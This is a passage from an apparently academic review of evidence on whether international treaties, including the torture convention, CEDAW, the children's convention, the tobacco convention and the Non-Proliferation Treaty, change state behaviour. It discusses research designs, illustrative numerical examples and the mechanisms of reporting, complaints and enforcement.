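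A simple correlation between ratification and prosecutions would prove little, because a government that believes in human rights may both ratify treaties and prosecute abusers. The study therefore sorted treaties into three groups. The first deals with physical abuse and supports criminal trials. It includes the torture and genocide conventions and the statute of the International Criminal Court. The second, which includes the ICCPR, also forbids physical abuse but does not ask for trials of individuals. Treaties in the third, such as CEDAW and the convention on children's rights, mostly concern other rights. If a general belief in human rights explained the trials, ratifying treaties from any group should predict them, but if the wording of the treaties mattered, the first group should be the strongest predictor.

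A country's score for each group and year was the share of available treaties it had ratified. The trial count came from State Department reports for 1976 to 2009 and included indictments, extraditions and pretrial detentions, since these can frighten an official even if he is never convicted. It covered only countries with at least some capacity to hold a fair trial.

Across all countries, ratifying treaties in the first group was associated with significantly more trials, but ratifying those in the second was not. Among countries that had gone through a democratic transition, ratifying all of the first group's treaties rather than none raised the probability of trying members of the old regime by about 30%. Independent courts strongly predicted trials in the worldwide sample but not among the transitional countries, perhaps because their courts varied less.

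This is some of the best evidence that the wording of a treaty matters in countries in transition, but it has gaps. Ratifying treaties in the third group was associated with fewer trials worldwide. Dancy and Sikkink had expected no relationship and could only speculate about the reason, so the scores may reflect something besides the treaties' wording. Their comparison is also less effective at ruling out a specific wish to punish the old regime than at ruling out a general enthusiasm for human rights. A new government that plans to put the generals on trial has a particular reason to ratify treaties that require trials.

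The growing length of the State Department's reports could also explain part of the result. A long report from 2005 may include a trial that a short one from 1980 would have left out, and by 2005 more states had ratified more treaties.

Among transitional countries that held trials, those that had ratified more of the first group's treaties were less likely to convict anyone, while those that had ratified more of the second group's were more likely to. The sample was small, and Dancy and Sikkink are cautious about the result. One possible reason for the lower likelihood of conviction is that treaties encourage prosecutors to open harder cases, in which the evidence is thin or the accused still has powerful friends. If so, a treaty could bring more officials to trial even though most of them would still go free.

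Officials may behave better if they fear being tried. Dancy and Sikkink cite research by Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink that links prosecutions to better human rights practices in transitional countries, both because trials deter and because the public learns from them that the old methods were crimes. They also note that the first wave of such trials, in Greece, Portugal, Argentina and Bolivia between 1975 and 1983, did not refer to international human rights law. A country with enough political will can evidently try its torturers without a treaty.

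### Legislators who can say no

A government can have a suspect beaten in a police station without passing a new law, but it often needs one to hold people for months without charge, ban a party or give soldiers police powers. In *Legislative Veto Players and the Effects of International Human Rights Agreements* (2015), Lupu argues that treaties can restrain governments when they need such laws. After ratification, a legislator who dislikes a repressive bill can object that it breaks the country's treaty commitments, and one who might have supported it risks more criticism for doing so. Lupu found that human rights treaties improved conduct more in states with more legislative veto players, which are people or bodies whose consent a policy change needs, such as a second chamber or a coalition partner.

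The number of veto players could matter. Suppose each one independently has a 20% chance of blocking a repressive bill, and ratification raises this to 30%.

| Veto players | Chance of blocking before ratification | Chance of blocking after ratification | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 3 | 49% | 66% | 17 |
| 10 | 89% | 97% | 8 |

The treaty has no effect where the ruler needs nobody's consent, and it adds little where ten bodies could already stop the bill. Few countries have that many real veto players, but by these numbers a treaty's effect could be largest between the two extremes, even without protests or lawsuits.

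A weakness of the veto-player argument is that veto players often belong to the same party. A constitution may require two chambers to agree, but if the president's allies control both, the second chamber is no obstacle. When Bukele's party won a large majority in El Salvador, the formal rules barely changed, but far fewer people could block his decisions.

Veto players can also block improvements. In a dualist system, where a treaty needs a statute to take effect in court, a coalition partner who would stop a repressive bill may also stop that statute. Lupu's finding therefore fits best where the main task is to prevent new abuses. It gives less reason to expect progress where torture is already routine and ending it requires new laws, retrained police and money.

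### Secure and insecure leaders

Courts and legislatures determine which abuses a government can commit without consequences, and leaders differ in how much they need to repress. In *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture* (2013), Courtenay Conrad and Emily Ritter start from two effects of ratification that scholars had usually treated separately. Ratification makes victims more likely to sue, which gives a leader a reason to repress less. It also makes protest more likely, and a leader who fears losing office may respond with more repression.

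Which effect is stronger depends on how secure the leader is. In this example with invented numbers, two leaders each value holding office at 100. Repression halves the chance that protesters will remove them. The treaty encourages protest and raises the expected loss from lawsuits over repression from 1 to 5.

| | Secure leader | Insecure leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing office without repression, before the treaty | 3% | 30% |
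| Gain from repression, less lawsuits | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 15 − 1 = 14 |
| Chance of losing office without repression, after the treaty | 4% | 40% |
| Gain from repression, less lawsuits | 2 − 5 = −3 | 20 − 5 = 15 |

Both leaders repress before the treaty. Afterwards the secure leader stops, because lawsuits would now do him more harm than a few protesters could. The insecure leader continues, and repression has even become slightly more useful to him.

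Conrad and Ritter tested this on the torture convention. The convention improved the protection of rights where leaders were secure and had no effect where they were insecure. So it did not make insecure leaders' conduct worse on average, although one might infer from the numbers in the illustration that it could.

Security in office is not enough by itself, because a ruler whom nobody can remove has nothing to fear from a lawsuit if his judges never rule against him. The argument works best for a leader who is secure in office but can still lose in court. Such leaders exist in partial democracies, for example a popular president in a country whose judges have long terms, but he may use his popularity to escape the courts' control, as Bukele did.

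Conrad and Ritter's book, *Contentious Compliance* (2019), gives more attention to the government's opponents. Governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do, so a treaty that makes repression more damaging for a government can also make dissidents bolder. Conrad and Ritter argue that treaties sometimes protect rights by changing this conflict, and that the effect depends on how much a leader would lose if removed from office.

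If they are right, counts of abuse can miss a real improvement. Suppose 10,000 people protest in a year and the police beat 500 of them. After ratification, 20,000 people protest and the police again beat 500. The number of victims stays the same, and so would the country's score, but each protester's risk falls from 5% to 2.5%. A study that ignores the number of protesters would find no improvement.

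### Two forecasts for countries in transition

Simmons expects ratification to have the most effect in countries in transition, where people have a reason and a chance to mobilise. Leaders of such countries are often insecure, since they may face an army that wants its power back, a divided coalition or an election they could easily lose. Conrad and Ritter predict little or no improvement under insecure leaders, because these leaders fear the protest that Simmons relies on to change their conduct.

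Simmons disagrees with Conrad and Ritter less than it first appears. Some leaders in a transition are secure, such as those who take office after a landslide. Simmons's evidence also covers schooling, health care and fair trials, while Conrad and Ritter's 2013 test concerns torture. An insecure president may well give in to a campaign for girls' schools, which threatens nobody's hold on power, and still let the police torture the organisers of a general strike.

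For physical abuse, the predictions can be set side by side.

| Country and leader | Simmons | Conrad and Ritter |
|---|---|---|
| In transition, insecure leader | Improvement | No change |
| In transition, secure leader | Improvement | Improvement |
| Stable autocracy, secure leader | No change | Improvement, if courts can act |
| Stable democracy, insecure leader | Little change | No change |

Only the first and third rows can distinguish the two accounts. A study would need to measure each leader's security and each country's political history, then estimate the effect of ratification in each combination. The groups would be small because stable autocracies with courts that can act are rare and, if Conrad is right about dictators, few of them ratify.

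Researchers would also have to measure how secure leaders were in office before ratification. If Hollyer and Rosendorff are right that signing the torture convention frightens off a dictator's opponents, researchers would find less torture under secure leaders who had joined the convention, as Conrad and Ritter did, even though nobody had gone to court. Changes in security that have little to do with human rights would help. For example, a president might suddenly face a close election because a rival party merged with another, or lose his main source of money when the oil price fell.

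Studies could also trace the steps between ratification and state conduct. Conrad and Ritter's explanation would gain support if ratification led to more lawsuits and secure leaders responded by disciplining the police. Mobilisation theory would gain support if ratification led to more protests and even insecure leaders responded by changing laws and releasing prisoners. Changes in reporting complicate both tests, because the press may be opening up just as an insecure leader holds office.

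Researchers must also choose the period over which to measure a treaty's effect. Suppose an insecure leader ratifies a treaty, responds to protests with torture and loses power two years later. His elected successor, who is secure in office, ends the torture. A study that assessed each leader separately would find no effect under the first and an improvement under the second, as Conrad and Ritter expect. A study that followed the country for ten years would find a transition in which people mobilised and torture fell, as Simmons expects. To distinguish between the two accounts, researchers would have to find out whether the treaty helped bring down the first leader.

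## Health and child welfare, and the limits of state capacity

Figures on vaccination, deaths and cigarette sales avoid most of the problems with abuse scores. But nearly every state has ratified the treaties on these subjects, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. They can study the short period when only some states had joined, or compare each state with its own past.

### Blending late joiners

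The Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges governments, among other things, to reduce child mortality and develop preventive health care. About a third of the world's states joined in 1990, another third in 1991 or 1992, and the rest in 1993 or later. In *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, Reinbold (2019) compared less developed countries that joined in 1990 with those that joined in 1993 or later.

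Reinbold used synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for each early joiner from a weighted blend of late ones. Suppose a country vaccinated 50% of its infants in the late 1980s. No late joiner was at 50%, but one was at 40% and another at 60%, so giving each a weight of one half produces a blend that starts at 50%. If the blend reaches 56% in 1992 and the country reaches 61%, the estimated effect of joining is 5 percentage points. The blend has to resemble the country in several ways at once, so he matched on population, income, foreign aid, democracy and the outcome itself, averaged over 1985 to 1989.

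Reinbold compared countries that joined in 1990 with blends of later joiners, using 43 early and 21 later joiners for mortality, and 41 and 18 for vaccination. Between 1991 and 1993, vaccination rates, averaged over five vaccines, were about 4 to 5 percentage points higher in the early joiners than in their blends, which he equates to between five and seven million more vaccinated children a year. Child deaths were lower by one or two per 1,000 births, but that difference was not statistically significant.

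Vaccination rates can rise much faster than child mortality falls. With help from UNICEF and other agencies, Djibouti raised its rates for four vaccines from about a quarter of children in 1999 to at least 63% in 2003. Deaths before the age of five fell only from 103 to 94 per 1,000 births, partly because malnutrition and poor sanitation persisted.

Reinbold's comparison group is free of ratifiers for only three years, because the late joiners began to ratify in 1993. The early joiners also started lower, with 51% of infants given the full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, compared with 69% in the late group. A blend of late joiners can't have a lower rate than the lowest country in it, so some of the worst-performing early joiners may have had no good match, and those countries also had the most room to catch up.

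Matching countries on their characteristics in the late 1980s also cannot account for what changed in 1990. Benin and Nepal legalised opposition parties in 1990 and Chile's dictatorship ended, and all three countries are among the early joiners. World leaders also held a summit on children that year, and the governments most committed to its aims may have been the quickest to ratify.

Reinbold found no significant effect with instrumental variables, matching to single countries or ordinary regression. He argues that synthetic control, which compares each country with a weighted blend of others, is more precise. In one of his matched comparisons, for example, Turkey was the counterpart for 25 of the 42 early joiners. That is a fair reason to prefer synthetic control, but a result that appears with only one of four methods is still fragile, and a meta-analysis of treaty studies found harmful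 effects for the same convention.

If the effect is real, it did not depend on established democracy. The early joiners averaged only 2.9 on Polity's ten-point democracy index in the late 1980s.

### Projecting the earlier trend

An interrupted time series needs no comparison countries. The researcher fits a trend to the years before ratification, extends it, and treats any later departure from it as the treaty effect. Suppose child mortality falls from 100 to 90 per 1,000 births in the five years before a state ratifies. If that decline continued in a straight line, the rate would be 80 five years after ratification. If the actual rate is 76, the estimated effect is four fewer deaths per 1,000 births.

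If donors begin paying for diarrhoea treatment in the same year, the estimate counts the lives saved as an effect of the treaty. When almost every state ratifies at about the same time, any worldwide change in those years is also attributed to the treaty. The straight line can be misleading even without an outside event. If mortality in the example keeps falling by 10% every five years, it will be 59 after twenty years. The line predicts 50, so a treaty that had no effect would seem to have caused nine extra deaths per 1,000 births.

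In *Did the UN convention on the rights of the child* (2020), Tait, Parnia and colleagues applied this method to 192 states, using five years of data before ratification and up to twenty after. They grouped states by income and by whether each scored at least 6 on the Polity scale at ratification. In *Can the health effects of widely-held societal norms be evaluated?* (2019), Tait, Abdillahi and colleagues had used the same design for CEDAW, the women's rights convention, in 187 states.

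The table shows where the two studies found a statistically significant effect. For CEDAW, "yes" means a jump at ratification, a change in the trend afterwards, or both.

| Group at ratification | CEDAW: women's life expectancy | CEDAW: women's death rate | Children's convention: child deaths, 5 years | Children's convention: child deaths, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, not democratic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
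| Low income, democratic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Middle income, not democratic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Middle income, democratic | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| High income, not democratic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High income, democratic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In low-income countries, CEDAW appears to have worked only in democracies, as one would expect if a treaty's effect depends on voters and courts. But only about ten low-income states counted as democratic. In middle-income countries, the only CEDAW effect appeared in non-democracies. For the children's convention, the five-year results in low-income states are the reverse of those for CEDAW. Tait and colleagues call their CEDAW findings somewhat perplexing and suspect that other changes may have distorted them.

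AIDS alone could explain the difference between the non-democratic and democratic low-income states if the epidemic was worse in the non-democratic ones. Half of the states had ratified CEDAW by 1989, just before the epidemic's worst years in Africa. Women's death rate there rose by 14% in the ten years after ratification, which no one could have predicted from a 1980s trend.

The results for the children's convention are more uniform but small. After ratification, mortality was below the projection by fewer than 15 deaths per 1,000 births in low-income states and by fewer than five in high-income states. Tait and colleagues conclude that mortality would have fallen without ratification, but by less. Half of the states had ratified by 1991, so the estimate would also include the benefits of any other campaign that began around then.

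Neither study can show much about partial democracies, because a cutoff at 6 puts a state that scores 5 in the same group as one that scores -10.

### Two opposite findings on tobacco

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, promotes cigarette taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) examines cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries that account for over 95% of the world total. Consumption per adult had been falling worldwide since about 1985, and it did not fall faster after 2003. Comparing consumption before and after the year the treaty became binding in each country gave much the same result.

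They also made a forecast that did not assume a straight-line trend. They used data from before 2003 to estimate how smoking varied with a country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and human development, then used later figures for those traits to predict later smoking. By 2013, the average adult in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more.

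Hoffman and colleagues suggest that many poorer governments could not carry out the policies they had adopted, and that tobacco companies moved their marketing to countries with looser rules. If so, the treaty may have increased smoking where governments were least able to resist the industry. But rising incomes also made cigarettes more affordable in those countries, and new members of the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco rules whether or not they had ratified the treaty.

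Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They compared smoking among people under 25 in the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 47.6 million. The estimated improvement was largest in low-income countries. In high-income countries, the share of young people who smoked fell more slowly than before ratification.

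The two studies measure different things, and young people can take up smoking less often while existing smokers smoke more. Paraje and colleagues have a good case for using each country's own ratification year and for ignoring trends from the 1970s. But their data come from a model that fills in years without surveys and smooths the results. Hoffman and colleagues avoided such data because smoothing removes the sudden breaks that this method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report similar results for the countries with the most surveys.

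Paraje and colleagues' estimate for low-income countries is hard to accept at face value. It implies that ratification cut the share of young people who smoke by more than a third within ten years. Yet in their own figures the share was 8.7% before ratification, 8.6% in the year of ratification and 8.2% afterwards. The estimate can be right only if the share would have risen to roughly 12% without ratification. They projected a curve instead of a straight line, and a curve that fits ten years of data well can bend sharply over the next ten.

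They also found that, relative to the earlier trend, youth smoking fell by about 22% in the 23 countries that substantially raised the tax share of cigarette prices around the time of ratification, and by 7% in the others. The governments that raised taxes may have been more determined to cut smoking. But a tax is also one of the few tobacco policies that a weak administration can carry out, because taxing a few large manufacturers is much easier than sending health inspectors to every bar.

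### Willing but unable

State capacity is a government's administrative ability to carry out what it has promised, which depends on such things as trained police, staffed clinics and reliable records. Chayes and Chayes blamed many treaty breaches on a lack of capacity, but did not test this across countries. In *Mind the Gap*, Cole (2015) tested it for the ICCPR with two-stage regression models, and found that states with more effective bureaucracies complied better with the covenant's rules on civil and political rights and on physical abuse. He concludes that governments often breach the covenant inadvertently.

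Capacity also limits how large a treaty effect can be. Suppose ratification raises the chance that a government seriously tries to end police torture from 40% to 60%. If its administration can carry out such a decision nine times in ten, the chance of success rises from 36% to 54%. If it can do so only three times in ten, the chance rises from 12% to 18%. Ratification changes the government's intentions equally in both cases, but the gain in conduct is a third as large in the second.

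Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie (2022), in *The Will and the Way*, tested whether a state needs both willingness and capacity to improve its human rights practices. They counted a government as willing if it had accepted procedures for individual complaints and inquiries under the main UN human rights treaties. They found that these practices improved where a willing government also had a highly capable bureaucracy, and concluded that neither willingness nor capacity is enough alone.

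Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie's measure of willingness is open to doubt, because governments with little to hide can accept complaints more easily, as Hathaway's figures for the torture convention suggest. Their main results also disappeared when they gave each country and each year its own baseline. They argue that this model is poorly suited to their question, because they wanted to compare countries with one another. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence mostly shows that better-administered countries behave better, not that a country's conduct improves when its administration does.

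State capacity is distinct from democracy. Cole (2016), in *Managing to mitigate abuse*, studied 134 countries between 1984 and 2010 and found that people were physically safer under stronger bureaucracies, independently of how democratic the country was. A treaty may therefore improve state conduct more in a partial democracy with competent officials than in a freer country without them.

Outside help can occasionally be more effective where the state is weak. Anaya-Muñoz and Murdie cite Milli Lake's research on the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the state's weakness let foreign organisations help run the courts, with surprisingly progressive results.

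### Stopping and providing

Weak state capacity may limit compliance with treaty bans as well as with promises to provide services. A government needs little capacity to stop closing newspapers or executing prisoners, but much police violence happens without an order from the top. Detectives who beat suspects to get confessions need another way to solve crimes, and giving them one may be harder than vaccinating children.

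Outsiders can also make up for missing state capacity more easily when a treaty commits a government to providing a service. Foreign agencies helped to pay for and run Djibouti's health programmes, but they could not have commanded its police. Vaccination also threatens nobody's hold on power, so a government that lacks only the means is likely to welcome help. When a government violates the torture convention, it may lack the means, the will or both, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

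Treaties make more allowance for weak states when the promise is to provide something than when it is to refrain from something. The children's convention requires a government to ensure a child's survival and development only "to the maximum extent possible", so a poor state can comply while many children still die. The ban on torture has no such qualification. A government that has tried and failed to control its police is still in breach, and its torture score looks the same as that of a government that never tried.

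None of these studies directly compares how much capacity limits the two kinds of promise. Cole's results show that capacity matters for physical abuse, where a treaty mainly requires the state to stop. Reinbold's suggest that poor states can provide more vaccinations within three years of ratifying, at least when donors are willing to help. A weak administration may therefore be at least as great an obstacle to ending abuse by officials who act without orders as it is to running a vaccination campaign.

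## Reporting, inspection and enforcement from outside

Outsiders might restrain a government where its courts, voters and journalists cannot. A treaty can require governments to report on themselves, let victims complain to an international body, provide for inspections or authorise penalties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* links the choice between these measures to what other states stand to lose. In disarmament, one state's cheating endangers all the others, which explains the interest in independent inspection. Human rights treaties, which lack the reciprocity of trade agreements, rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints.

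### A pooled verdict on treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the widest review so far, collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties in every major field. Its meta-analysis statistically combined 199 estimates from 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but on average those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not.

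*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, also reports that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour, while the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more.

The review also compared four design features. Transparency mechanisms share information, oversight mechanisms monitor the parties, complaint mechanisms handle grievances, and enforcement mechanisms punish breaches, for example with financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results.

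That finding is based on few treaties. According to *More harm than good*, Down To Earth's press account of the review, enforcement mechanisms were present in 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties, 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. If these counts are right, the case for enforcement outside trade and finance rests on two environmental treaties, which may have done better for other reasons. The review cannot show whether enforcement would reduce torture, because none of the human rights treaties it covered had an enforcement mechanism.

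The review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism, alongside fines and legal penalties. Under that broader definition, public criticism by a UN committee might have counted as enforcement instead of oversight.

Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the later legal steps. Reforms that governments make before they ratify could also explain the difference. If either explanation is right, ratification itself caused less of the change.

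### What a Z-statistic measures

The reviewers converted each result to a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so that they could combine outcomes as different as trade flows and torture.

| Study | Estimated effect | Standard error | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade treaty | Trade rises by 2% | 0.5 | 4 |
| Health treaty | 10 fewer child deaths per 1,000 births | 10 | 1 |

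The trade result has the higher Z because it is more precise, although most people would think the health result far more important if it were true. Their average, 2.5, can't be converted back into money or lives.

Better data probably makes trade treaties look more effective by comparison. Trade economists have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, whereas most torture researchers have one rough grade per country per year. But imprecise data cannot explain the whole gap between the results for trade and human rights treaties. If human rights treaties nearly always helped a little, the average of many imprecise results would still be clearly positive.

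A meta-analysis also cannot remove an error that most of its sources share, and many studies of torture used scores that had not been corrected for stricter monitoring. Its average can hide real differences too. Down To Earth mentions two studies of the torture convention: one found less torture a year after signing, and the other found more. If each was right about the period it covered, an average near zero would be wrong for both periods.

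OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?*, a reply to the law professor Eric Posner, argues that his fixation on external enforcement overlooks how people use treaties in domestic politics. Israeli rights groups, for example, have relied on the torture convention to argue for changes in detention practices. A treaty that works this way could help in some countries and do nothing in others, and its average effect might be close to zero.

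### From a state report to the local press

In principle, reporting is the weakest kind of outside monitoring because the government being examined supplies the first account. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, argue that its value comes from how other people use the opportunity it creates.

A country that joins the torture convention must report to the Committee against Torture, a body of independent experts, within a year and at least every four years after that. The committee questions the government's representatives in person and then publishes its recommendations. Before the meeting, citizen groups can send "shadow reports" that correct or add to the government's account. Newspapers may cover the exchange, and legislators who already wanted a reform can quote the recommendations.

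Many governments do not submit the reports they owe. By the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties had never submitted a report, and another 37 had a later report overdue. Somalia's first report was 26 years late. Autocracies tend to submit reports that hide problems. New democracies are much less likely than other states to report, but when they do, their reports are unusually good. Creamer and Simmons suggest that these governments wait until they are ready for the political consequences.

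For reports considered between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports per country, and in most years local groups sent more of them than international groups did. Groups submitted few reports on countries where torture was rare, and local groups usually submitted two or three where it was regular. Where torture was systematic, local groups were much more reluctant to write than international ones. The committee therefore gets the most local help on countries where abuse is serious but groups have some freedom to report it, as in many partial democracies.

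Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries for coverage of the committee and found that it rose sharply in the year of a review. Venezuela had rarely reported to the committee, and its press hardly mentioned the committee until 2014, when 25 articles covered the country's review. The coverage did not restrain the government, however. UN investigators concluded in 2020 that state agents had committed killings and torture since 2014 that amounted to crimes against humanity.

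The legislative records show slower and more partial results.

| Country | Committee's recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 2009: adopt the convention's definition of torture | A first bill stalled. A second became law in 2016, without a clause ruling out amnesties and time limits |
| Argentina | 2004: create a national body to prevent torture | A law passed in 2012, after a UN visit that year |
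| Mexico | 2012: strengthen the law against torture | A new general law in 2017 |

In Argentina, one senator urged his colleagues to hurry because the UN visitors would be coming back, which is good evidence that the procedure influenced the timing. Creamer and Simmons do not claim that it caused these laws, and a law against torture may change little about how police treat detainees. They chose Latin America because it had active citizen groups and a fairly free press, so the cases show what can happen under good conditions.

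### What repeated reviews seem to change

Their statistical test covers 154 parties to the convention between 1988 and 2014. A first review may improve a country's record, and a better record may make the next review more likely, so the test has to account for both effects. Controlling for the record in an ordinary regression removes part of the effect of reviews, but omitting it mixes that effect with any tendency of better performers to report more often.

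Creamer and Simmons instead weight each observation by how surprising it is. Suppose one country's income, institutions and history gave it a 25% chance of a review in a given year, while another's gave it 80%. If the committee reviews both, the first counts 1 / 0.25, or 4 times, and the second 1 / 0.80, or 1.25 times. The weighting makes reviewed and unreviewed countries similar on every trait that went into the calculation. (The actual weights are rescaled so that they average about 1.)

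They measured conduct two years later with Fariss's corrected scores, which are expressed in standard deviations. A single review had an estimated effect of 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the model, indistinguishable from it. One additional review in a country's history was associated with a score 0.235 higher. By comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was removing authoritarian officers from the police and army.

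The effect looks large for a meeting held every few years, though Creamer and Simmons call it modest. If each extra review added the same amount, four would add 0.94 to a country's score, but Argentina's rose by only 0.63 between 2004 and 2013. Part of the estimate may reflect something else that grew over the same period.

Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that shared trends of this kind can produce false treaty effects. The warning applies here because a country's number of reviews can only go up. Creamer and Simmons include a worldwide time trend, and their confidence intervals allow for similarity from year to year within a country. This answers part of the objection, but a single straight trend cannot account for some countries improving faster than others.

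They also calculated that the estimate would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level if countries that underwent reviews already scored about 0.1 better for reasons missing from the data. That difference is roughly half the rise in Ukraine's score after the 2004 Orange Revolution, so a government's unrecorded commitment to reform could plausibly produce it.

Another reason for doubt is that Fariss's scores, the outcome measure, depend heavily on records of mass killing. The result is therefore better evidence that frequently reviewed governments became less violent overall than that their police tortured fewer suspects.

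This positive result is compatible with the null average in the meta-analysis. Hoffman and colleagues compared treaties by what their texts provide for, while Creamer and Simmons compared parties to one treaty by how often they had gone through its review procedure. Of those 154 parties, 53 had completed three or more reviews. If those 53 improved by 0.3 and the rest not at all, the average party would improve by only 0.1, which could easily be missed in a study of membership alone.

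Researchers cannot learn much about the effect of reporting by comparing the texts of human rights treaties, because every major human rights treaty requires it. There is no similar group of treaties without reporting to serve as a comparison.

### Complaints from repressive states

A complaint procedure lets a victim take a case beyond the national courts, which should matter most where those courts are weak. Under the ICCPR's optional protocol, for example, the victim must normally try the domestic courts first, unless they are too slow or plainly offer no remedy. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the covenant, then decides whether the state broke it. The committee's decisions, known as "views", lack the binding force of a court judgment, and the committee cannot make a state carry them out.

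The cross-country studies by Neumayer and by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found little evidence that this protects people on average. *From Judgment to Justice* (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2010) reported that governments had responded satisfactorily to only about one in eight of the committee's findings against them.

Kyrgyzstan shows how a partial democracy can avoid carrying out an unwelcome decision. In 2016 the committee found that Azimjon Askarov, a human rights activist serving a life sentence, had been tortured and unfairly tried, and it called for his release. At the time, the Kyrgyz constitution obliged the state to act on such decisions. The Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court, and voters approved constitutional amendments that removed the obligation. The lower court upheld the sentence in January 2017, and Askarov died in prison in 2020.

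The committee's decision forced a new hearing, which he probably would not have had otherwise. But Kyrgyz judges still decided the outcome, and the government could change the law that gave the decision legal force in Kyrgyzstan.

A more repressive government can withdraw from the complaints procedure. Belarus executed two men in 2010 while their complaints were pending before the committee, and it left the optional protocol effective February 2023. Because the procedure depends on the state's consent, it is least secure in countries where people have few other ways to seek redress.

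### Regional courts

Europe, the Americas and Africa have courts whose human rights judgments are binding. The European system is the strongest because a committee of the member governments follows up each judgment.

In *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014), Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten tested the influence of the European Court of Human Rights, using its judgments on the rights of gay, lesbian and transgender people. They looked at countries that were not party to the case, so that they would not count a state's formal compliance with an order as a wider change in policy. A judgment against one country made similar reforms more likely in others. The effect was especially large where public support for these rights was low, provided that national courts could use the European precedent to strike down laws or the government was not hostile to reform.

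This is some of the best evidence that an outside court can substitute for pressure from voters. But it does not show that the court can work without domestic institutions, because in each favourable case national judges or ministers were willing to act on the ruling.

A case from Peru supports the same conclusion. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru's amnesty laws could not protect those responsible for a massacre at Barrios Altos, a district of Lima. Peruvian courts reopened the case, and in 2009 they convicted the former president, Alberto Fujimori. But he had fallen from power in 2000, before the ruling, and his government had tried to withdraw from the court's jurisdiction. In December 2023, Peru released him although the court had told it not to.

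Several African governments restricted access to the regional court after it began to rule on their conduct. Individuals can sue there directly only if their state has made a special declaration. Rwanda withdrew its declaration in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, and Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020.

Expulsion is the heaviest penalty available to such systems, but it can also end victims' access to an international court. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. People in Russia cannot bring complaints to the European court about anything that happened after that.

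### Borrowing penalties from trade

Some governments have tried to enforce human rights by writing conditions into trade agreements, so that an abusive partner can lose something it values. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton found that governments became less repressive after joining agreements with enforceable conditions, but not after joining agreements whose conditions were only declaratory.

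In *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited* (2013), Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt reexamined the result. They argued that governments already inclined to respect rights were more willing to accept enforceable conditions, and found that the conditions had little effect after accounting for this. The dispute repeats the one between von Stein and Simmons over the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII.

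### Treaties against the bomb

In arms control, other states have their own reasons to monitor compliance and respond to violations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most members have never built a bomb, but most had not tried to before they joined.

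In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for governments' preferences by estimating them from the other treaties those governments had joined, as Lupu had done in his study of human rights treaties. Ratification was still associated with a substantially lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

The same approach found no effect for the torture convention or the ICCPR. This contrast fits the idea that treaties constrain states more when a breach threatens others, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. A state's treaty record may also be a poor guide to whether it wants nuclear weapons. Inspection, the threat of sanctions, American security guarantees and the knowledge that neighbours had made the same promise could all have contributed, and the estimate does not separate their effects.

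Inspection has sometimes failed. Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969 and ran a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Until then they had mainly checked the materials and sites that Iraq declared. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the government had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection had exposed the breach years earlier, but the states that wanted to stop North Korea could not agree on an offer it would accept or a threat it would heed.

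In 1997 the agency responded to the Iraqi case with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that outside evaluation is also voluntary under the World Health Organization's health regulations, and that governments assess their own readiness and can manipulate the result.

### A weapons programme without inspectors

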